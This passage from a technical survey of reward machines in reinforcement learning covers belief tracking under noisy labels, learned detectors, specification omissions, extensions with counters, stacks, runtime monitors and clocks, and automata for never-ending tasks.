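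### Keeping track of an uncertain machine state

A detector can be right 99% of the time and still be wrong about a third of the times it reports coffee. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, show this with an office of 108 cells, two of which have coffee. Their sensor detects real coffee with probability 0.99 and correctly reports its absence with the same probability. If the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, the probability of coffee after a positive report is

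(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

Real coffee is so rare that false reports from the 106 other cells make up a large share of all coffee reports. The office has only one cell, and the same formula gives a probability of 0.48 that a report of the office is true.

Parac and colleagues therefore replace the single machine state with a belief, which assigns a probability to every machine state. After each step, the new belief in state u′ is

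b′(u′) = Σᵤ Σ_σ P(σ) b(u), summed over the pairs (u, σ) for which δᵤ(u, σ) = u′

where P(σ) is the probability that σ is the true label, given the sensor reports. After a single report of coffee, the belief is about 0.35 for "no coffee yet" and 0.65 for "has coffee". The policy is a neural network that takes both the environment state and this belief as input, so the agent can learn, for example, to visit a second coffee cell before going to the office.

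The reward also depends on the belief. If success is worth 1 and failure −1, the agent's reward at each step is the increase in the probability of the accepting state minus the increase in the probability of the rejecting state. Reward shaping uses the potential averaged over the belief.

This belief update treats every report as new evidence. Suppose the agent stands in an empty cell and checks three times, and the sensor reports coffee once and nothing twice. If the errors are independent, the probability of coffee given these reports is about 0.0002. But the belief in "has coffee" stays at about 0.65, because the coffee report raised it to that level and the machine has no transition back. If the sensor makes the same mistake all three times, the belief rises to about 0.96.

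*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) addresses this problem by comparing agents that trust each detected label, agents that update a belief one label at a time, and agents with a model that predicts the machine state from the whole history. The history-based model can learn that three reports from the same cell are not independent evidence, and it was the most reliable in the paper's experiments.

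Parac and colleagues also learn the machine itself from noisy labels. Their method, Prob-IRM, samples many possible label sequences from the sensor probabilities and searches for a small machine that fits most of them. Earlier methods looked for a new machine whenever an episode contradicted the current one. With noisy labels, this would fit the machine to sensor errors. Prob-IRM searches for a new one only when the final beliefs disagree too much, on average, with the actual outcomes of the episodes.

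In tests in discrete and continuous environments with different amounts of noise, the method performed about as well as methods that used handwritten machines, and better than an agent that relied on a recurrent neural network, which has its own learned memory. However, the method assumes that the agent always knows for certain whether an episode ended in success or failure, for example because a person checks. That check stops the agent from being rewarded for coffee that only the sensor detected. A designer who computes the final reward from the sensor doesn't have this protection.

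### Learning the detectors

For some tasks, nobody has a detector. In 2024 Elena Umili, Francesco Argenziano and Roberto Capobianco proposed neural reward machines, which learn the labelling function while the agent learns the task. The designer supplies the machine but no labelled images. A neural network turns each observation into probabilities for the propositions, and a probabilistic version of the machine turns these into predicted rewards. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the predicted rewards and those the agent received.

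Umili and colleagues report that agents using this method outperformed deep-learning agents that could not use the machine. They also gave a method for checking whether a specification contains enough information to identify its propositions, and it runs about a thousand times faster than the earlier technique.

This check matters because rewards do not always determine the labels. If the task is to visit the coffee cell and the mail cell in either order, a network that swaps their labels still predicts every reward correctly. The mistake is harmless here, but it would matter if the designer reused the network for "fetch coffee, then go to the office".

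In 2025 Hazem Dewidar and Umili published a fully learnable version, which learns the machine as well as the labelling function. They report that it outperformed earlier methods based on recurrent networks. With this version the designer writes no formula, so there is no specification to check the learned machine against, and its propositions need not correspond to anything a person would name. In both versions, the training rewards must come from somewhere else, and if they are wrong, the detectors learn to reproduce the error.

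### What the formula leaves out

Even with perfect labels and no discounting, the agent is rewarded only for what the formula requires. Suppose a cleaner has just mopped part of the corridor, and the formula doesn't mention the wet floor. The route across it takes 6 steps and the dry route takes 10, and both always succeed. With γ = 0.9, the routes are worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, so the agent crosses the wet floor and leaves footprints. With γ = 1 and a deadline of 100 steps, both routes are worth 1, so the agent has no reason to choose the dry one.

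The vocabulary limits what the reward can depend on. If no proposition stands for a wet floor, two walks that differ only in the footprints they leave have the same labels, so any simple reward machine gives them the same rewards. Once someone notices the omission, the designer can easily correct it by adding a proposition w, building a detector for it and replacing ¬d with ¬d ∧ ¬w in the formula. The machine still has four states. It is harder to think of wet floors, and everything else that matters in an office, before the agent does any damage.

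A formula can also be wrong about things it does mention. The co-safe version of the coffee task bans broken decorations only until the delivery, but the designer may not want the agent to break a vase on the way back. Listing short label sequences that the machine accepts would reveal this problem, because {c}, {o}, {d} is one of them. The list would not reveal the wet floor, which doesn't appear in any label.

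Toro Icarte and colleagues concede in their 2022 article that reward machines do not solve this problem. Alur and colleagues note that a logical specification does have an advantage, because someone can test a finished policy against the formula regardless of how the agent learned it. The test can reveal that the agent took the unreliable route or, with better sensors, that it never had any coffee. But an agent that crosses the wet floor passes, because it has done everything the formula requires.

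## Which tasks need more than a finite machine?

A designer who forgot the wet floor can add a proposition for it. A reward machine cannot express other tasks even if the labels report every relevant event, because it has a fixed number of states and these tasks need unlimited memory. One example is delivering exactly as many parcels as the agent has collected. Since 2023, researchers have added counters, stacks, stored values and clocks to reward machines, or made the labels more expressive. Some of these changes give the machine more memory, while others only make a finite machine easier to write.

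### Why no finite machine can match two totals

Suppose a robot presses one button each time it collects a parcel at a shelf and another each time it delivers one at the office, then rings a bell at the end. When it rings the bell, it should earn a reward of 1 if it has collected at least one parcel and delivered exactly as many as it collected, and 0 otherwise. The environment state records only the robot's cell.

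No reward machine with finitely many states can handle this task. A machine with k states must reach the same state after at least two of the k + 1 histories in which the robot has collected 1, 2, …, k + 1 parcels and delivered none. We can call the numbers of parcels in those two histories i and j, with i < j. If the robot then delivers i parcels and rings the bell, the reward should be 1 after the first history and 0 after the second. But the machine gives the same reward in both cases, because it starts from the same state and reads the same labels.

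For each state of a machine, the histories that lead to it are exactly those that match some regular expression. A machine with k states therefore sorts histories into at most k such groups, but the parcel task needs a separate group for every possible number of undelivered parcels.

A finite machine is enough if the count has a limit. If the robot can hold at most ten parcels, the machine needs 12 ordinary states, one for "nothing collected yet" and eleven for 0 to 10 undelivered parcels. A maximum episode length also limits the count, so a finite machine exists for every task with such a maximum, though it may be huge. The count can also be part of the environment state. If the robot can observe its own load, the machine can use a proposition for "load empty" instead of counting, and two ordinary states are enough.

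### Counters

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds one or more counters to a reward machine. A transition can depend on whether a counter is zero, and it can add or subtract a fixed whole number, as long as the counter doesn't go below zero. The parcel task needs one counter and two ordinary states. Labels not listed in the table change nothing.

| State | Label | Counter before | Next state | Change to counter | Reward |
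|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (nothing collected) | collect | 0 | u₁ | +1 | 0 |
| u₀ | deliver or bell | 0 | terminal | 0 | 0 |
| u₁ | collect | any | u₁ | +1 | 0 |
| u₁ | deliver | above 0 | u₁ | −1 | 0 |
| u₁ | deliver | 0 | terminal | 0 | 0 |
| u₁ | bell | 0 | terminal | 0 | 1 |
| u₁ | bell | above 0 | terminal | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary reward machine is the special case that never changes its counters. At the other extreme, an automaton with two unbounded counters can simulate any computer program. So no algorithm can decide, for every two-counter automaton, whether some sequence of labels earns the reward, because that algorithm would also solve the halting problem. For a DFA, a simple search of the states is enough to decide this.

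Counterfactual experience still works if the counts have a bound. In an episode of at most H steps, no counter can exceed H times the largest increment. Counterfactual Q-learning (CQL), the version of CRM by Bester and colleagues, updates every combination of machine state and counter value up to that bound. It converges for the same reason as CRM: the next cell does not depend on the machine state or the counters. For the parcel task with H = 100, this means 2 × 101 = 202 updates per step. With three states and two counters it would be 3 × 101² = 30,603. The program can reduce this by updating only counter values it has already met. (The published pseudocode starts its loop at 1, but an implementation must include 0, where every counter starts.)

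Bester and colleagues tested CQL in LetterEnv, a gridworld with letters on some cells. The agent must visit A until it turns into B after N visits, then visit B and C, and then visit D exactly N times. They compared CQL with CRM, with and without shaping, over 40 runs. CQL needed fewer steps, but the comparison favoured it because the CRM agents had a separate machine for each N and had to learn a separate policy for each, while the CQL agent learned all values of N together. One large reward machine with a state for every pair of automaton state and counter value would have given CRM the same updates as CQL.

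In an office task, the agent had to collect a random number of letters, make one coffee for each recipient and deliver everything. The counting automaton needs two counters and three ordinary states for any number of letters, whereas the reward machine grows with the maximum number of letters. Bester and colleagues report that CQL also learned faster than CRM on this task, but they ran only five trials.

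No compiler turns a temporal-logic formula into a counting automaton, so the designer has to write it. Bester and colleagues had ChatGPT produce an automaton from an English description, but the task, delivering one item of mail without breaking a decoration, needs no counter. Their example therefore doesn't show whether a language model can write the counting automata that a DFA cannot replace.

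### A stack

Some tasks depend on the order of earlier events as well as their number. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must find treasure in a maze and then retrace its path exactly. The paper's machine has a stack, a list that it can read and change only at the top. The machine pushes each of the robot's moves onto the stack on the way in. On the way out, it checks that each move is the opposite of the top symbol and then removes that symbol.

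Pushdown reward machines can reward every pattern in the deterministic context-free languages, which include matching brackets and the syntax of most programming languages. A machine with one counter is a special case, since a stack of identical symbols is a counter. Two counters are more powerful than one stack, but much less convenient for remembering a path. After n moves, the machine must distinguish exponentially many paths, so it needs exponentially many combinations of counter values.

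The stack also makes the agent's state space very large. With four directions and up to 20 moves, there are (4²¹ − 1)/3, or about 1.5 trillion, possible stacks. Varricchione and colleagues therefore give the policy only the top k symbols. With k = 1, there are five cases, one for each direction and one for an empty stack. This is enough in the maze, because the next move home depends only on the top symbol.

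In other tasks the hidden symbols matter. In one test, there were one to five paint stains. The machine pushed one symbol for each stain, and the agent had to request one unit of soap per stain. The agent's policy improved with each extra symbol it could see, and was optimal only when it could see all five.

Varricchione and colleagues also give a test for whether k symbols are enough, which solves the full problem and then checks that all states with the same top k symbols have the same value and the same best actions. The test therefore requires solving the problem that the shorter view was meant to avoid. It is also stricter than necessary, because two robots in the same maze cell with the same top symbol may have different distances left to travel, and so different values, even though both should make the same move.

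They trained agents on mazes of three sizes. The table shows which ones learned the task.

| Agent | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, top symbol visible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stack, all symbols visible | Yes | No | No |
| Counters, Q-learning | Yes | No | No |
| Counters, CQL | No | No | No |

The counting automaton stored the path as a number in base 4. Because it can add only fixed amounts, recording one move took exponentially many small additions, and CQL then had exponentially many counter values to update. Episodes also had a wall-clock time limit, which probably cut many of them short. The experiment shows that counters are a poor way to store a path, but it doesn't show that counterfactual learning is a poor method. In a version of LetterEnv, where one counter is enough, CQL and the agent that saw only the top symbol performed best.

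Varricchione and colleagues also adapted HRM to machines with a stack. In a 20 × 20 delivery world, the hierarchical agents learned faster than agents using plain Q-learning. After training on four deliveries per episode, they could also complete eight. In a version of Water World, the agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then two others in an order that depended on the stack. On the larger of two maps, an agent with the machine succeeded consistently from the 20th training episode, while a recurrent network without it did not learn the task.

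There is no version of CRM for pushdown machines yet. Listing every stack is impractical. If the agent is shown only the top symbol and a counterfactual step removes it, the update needs the value of the next state, which depends on the symbol underneath. The program would have to guess the symbol underneath or take it from a stack that had actually occurred.

There is also no automatic translation from a specification language. Varricchione and colleagues suggest using LR(k) grammars, which programmers use to describe the syntax of programming languages, because existing methods can turn them into deterministic pushdown automata.

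### Specifications that store values

Even with counters or a stack, the designer must list every possible label in advance. Suppose a screen at the shelf shows how many parcels to deliver. A counting automaton needs a separate label and transition for each number the screen might show. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) avoids this by using the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which software engineers use to check the events of a running program. An RML specification can store the number in a variable n, require one delivery, subtract 1 from n and repeat until n is 0.

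The translation works like formula progression. A monitor rewrites the specification after each event, and the rewritten specification becomes the machine state. The monitor outputs one of four verdicts: true, false, currently true or currently false. The designer assigns a reward to each verdict and can add a bonus whenever the remaining specification changes. Unlike potential-based shaping, this bonus can change which policy is best.

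RML can express everything regular expressions can, and it can also count. It is not yet known exactly how expressive it is or which questions about its specifications are decidable. An RML monitor may have infinitely many states, and if it does, tabular Q-learning is not guaranteed to converge.

Donnelly and colleagues changed LetterEnv so that A shows a number N from 1 to 10 and the agent then has to visit B once, C once and D N times. For N up to 3, their agent learned faster than a counting automaton with Q-learning but slower than one with CQL. Above 3, the counting automata failed because the researchers had arbitrarily given them transitions only for numbers up to 3. The failure therefore shows that listing each number is inconvenient, rather than a limit on what counters can express.

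In another test, N was always 1 and training lasted 1,000 episodes. The agent learned the task when it could see the monitor's state, with or without the bonus. An earlier system that hid this state did not learn the task reliably.

A counting automaton can represent the task "visit C if A occurred fewer than M times, and D otherwise" with a number of states that does not depend on M. It starts its counter at M and subtracts 1 for each A until it reaches zero, so the counter is above zero exactly when A occurred fewer than M times. Donnelly and colleagues also claim that counting automata grow with M in this task, because they can only test whether a counter is zero and so need a branch for each value up to M. But counting down from M requires only that zero test.

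They leave counterfactual experience to future work. An agent could apply each event to every remaining specification it has met so far, as it could with formula progression, but it could not do this for infinitely many specifications.

### Clocks

*About Time* studies timed reward machines, which have clocks that measure elapsed time. A transition can require, for example, that a taxi pick up its passenger by time 14, and it can reset clocks to zero. Before each action, the agent also chooses how long to wait.

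Timed machines are still finite if their clocks take only whole-number values. Let M be the largest number that appears in any condition. All clock values above M have the same effect, so each clock needs only M + 2 values (0 to M, and "more than M"). Such a machine is a short way of writing a larger reward machine that also reads the chosen delays.

With real-valued time, there may be no optimal policy. In one example from the paper, the agent must wait for some time before its first move, but waiting reduces its return. With γ = 0.9, the agent earns about 11.13 if it waits 0.1. It can always earn more by choosing a shorter positive delay, with returns approaching 11.3, but a delay of exactly 0 violates the waiting requirement and reduces the return to about −3.7.

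The paper's method therefore looks for a nearly optimal policy. It sorts clock values into finitely many groups. The values in each group satisfy the same conditions and will reach their next whole numbers in the same order. Within each group, the method considers only values close to whole numbers. Q-learning on this finite model comes as close as desired to the best return, but the proof requires a high enough γ.

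The experiments used a taxi gridworld with 500 states and a 64-cell version of Frozen Lake in which actions succeed 80% of the time. The results are averages over 10 runs of up to 300,000 steps.

| Environment | Product states, whole-number clocks | Of these, reached | Product states, real-valued clocks | Of these, reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, first task | 51,000 | 1,050 | 1,402,500 | 3,148 |
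| Taxi, second task | 127,500 | 910 | 23,358,000 | 2,990 |
| Frozen Lake, first task | 13,056 | 1,693 | 2,242,368 | 5,763 |
| Frozen Lake, second task | 768 | 174 | 2,880 | 247 |

In the second taxi task, real-valued clocks made the product 183 times as large, but the agent reached only about three times as many states. No experiment took more than six minutes.

Counterfactual experience with nearby clock values and other delays raised returns and shortened episodes in both environments. But for each transition, the program kept only the 15 counterfactual experiences with the highest rewards. In Frozen Lake, where outcomes are random, this selection can make risky actions look better than they are, for the same reason as the shortcut in the section on CRM.

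### Conditions on data and signals

Olivieri and colleagues use first-order specifications, whose labels are built from conditions on data instead of propositions. One such condition is "the robot is within distance r of the object, the object's ID is H123 and its weight is below 10". In the full logic, a condition can also compare a variable with its own next value. A formula could then require n to rise by 1 at the next step, which turns n into a counter. This logic is undecidable in general.

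Olivieri and colleagues therefore leave out these comparisons across time. Their program replaces each data condition with a new proposition and compiles the resulting ordinary LTLf formula into a DFA. During training, a solver for the chosen kind of data, such as real arithmetic, takes the place of a handwritten labelling function and checks which conditions hold after each step. The machine is an ordinary reward machine, so CRM applies unchanged. However, the compiler treats the new propositions as unrelated. It doesn't account for the fact that a robot within 1 metre of an object is also within 2 metres, so the DFA may contain states that never occur.

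Their tests of CRM with HER, described earlier, used specifications of this kind, with 20 runs per method. Only the combination learned the hardest of the four parking tasks, in which the car had to pass two checkpoints in either order and then park in a given space at the right angle, all within 300 steps. In the other environment, a robot arm with two joints, no method was best in all three tasks.

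Signal temporal logic (STL) describes how measured quantities change over time. An STL formula can state that the gap to the car ahead falls below 10 metres at some point in the next 2 seconds. The formula's robustness is the margin by which it is true or false, so it is 3 if the smallest gap is 7 metres and −2 if the smallest gap is 12 metres. Before the 2 seconds are over, a monitor can compute only a range for the final robustness.

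Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use such margins as events in a handwritten reward machine, so a transition can require, for example, a robustness of at least 1. They do not compile the STL formula into an automaton, because the automaton is typically large and hides the task's meaning. They also use STL to detect when an agent is stuck, so that the machine can end the episode. Their case studies are a gridworld with a key and a door, balancing a pole on a cart, and highway driving.

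An event now depends on recent history rather than one step, so the environment state and machine state may no longer determine the reward. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues recommend formulas that cover short periods, and they add the robustness values to the agent's observations. CRM could then work, because the events come from the real signal and do not depend on the machine state. However, CRM needs an off-policy algorithm, and their agents learn with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is on-policy.

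The table compares the extensions.

| Extension | What it can express | Decidability or size of translation | Does CRM still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | Matching totals with one counter, any computable pattern with two | Handwritten; undecidable with two counters whether any history earns a reward | Yes, up to a bound on the counts |
| Stack | Deterministic context-free patterns | Handwritten; the same question is decidable; number of stacks can be exponential in episode length | No version yet |
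| RML | Regular patterns, counting and stored values; exact power unknown | Rewritten step by step; possibly infinitely many states; decidability open | Untested |
| Whole-number clocks | The same as a finite machine that reads delays | Up to M + 2 values per clock, multiplied over all clocks | Yes, usually for nearby values only |
| Real-valued clocks | Conditions on exact delays | Finitely many groups of clock values, but far more than with whole numbers | Yes, on the finite model |
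| First-order conditions, no comparisons across time | Finite-machine patterns over data | The same as LTLf, if the solver can decide the conditions | Yes, unchanged |
| STL events | Finite-machine patterns over events in recent signals | No translation of the formula; an online monitor evaluates it | Possible with an off-policy algorithm and enough history in the state |

### Tasks that never end

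In LTL, the task of returning to both A and B forever is G F A ∧ G F B. If no cell is both A and B, a robot needs only two memory states for this task, one for "A is next" and one for "B is next". The task is difficult because, as with G F A alone, no finite history is enough to determine whether the robot has succeeded.

A Büchi automaton solves this by changing the acceptance rule. It reads an infinite sequence and accepts if it passes through an accepting state, or takes an accepting transition, infinitely often. Here the accepting transition goes from "B is next" back to "A is next", which completes a round.

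A single reward for the first accepting transition would let the robot stop after one round. Rewarding every round removes that incentive, but with discounting it can favour a route on which the robot is certain to fail eventually. Suppose a safe round takes 10 steps and always succeeds. A shortcut down the stairs takes 2 steps, but each time the robot has a 10% chance of falling and never moving again. With γ = 0.9, the safe route is worth 0.9⁹ / (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.59 and the stairs are worth 0.81 / (1 − 0.729) ≈ 2.99, so the robot takes the stairs even though it will eventually fall with probability 1. The safe route is better only if γ is above about 0.987.

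Averaging the reward over time fixes this example, since taking the stairs then earns 0 per step and the safe route earns 0.1. But it fails if the stairs are dangerous only on the first descent. Taking them then earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 per step on average, so the robot uses the stairs to complete rounds more often, despite a 10% risk of failure. The formula requires the rounds to continue forever but doesn't require them to be frequent. The larger machine from the previous section, which tracks the transitions the agent has observed, avoids this problem.

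Some formulas also need a different kind of automaton. For example, no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy F G a ("from some point on, a always holds"). If one did, it would have to reach an accepting state after enough consecutive steps with a. We could then add one step without a, followed by enough steps with a to reach an accepting state again, and repeat this forever. The automaton would visit accepting states infinitely often, so it would accept this sequence even though a keeps failing.

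The limit-deterministic automata described earlier avoid this by guessing when the last failure has passed. Deterministic Rabin automata instead use a stronger acceptance rule, under which some states must occur infinitely often and others only finitely often. F G a needs only two states, which record whether a held on the last step. But giving a positive reward for each step where a holds does not capture the rule, because an agent that fails on every tenth step violates the formula and still collects 90% of the reward.
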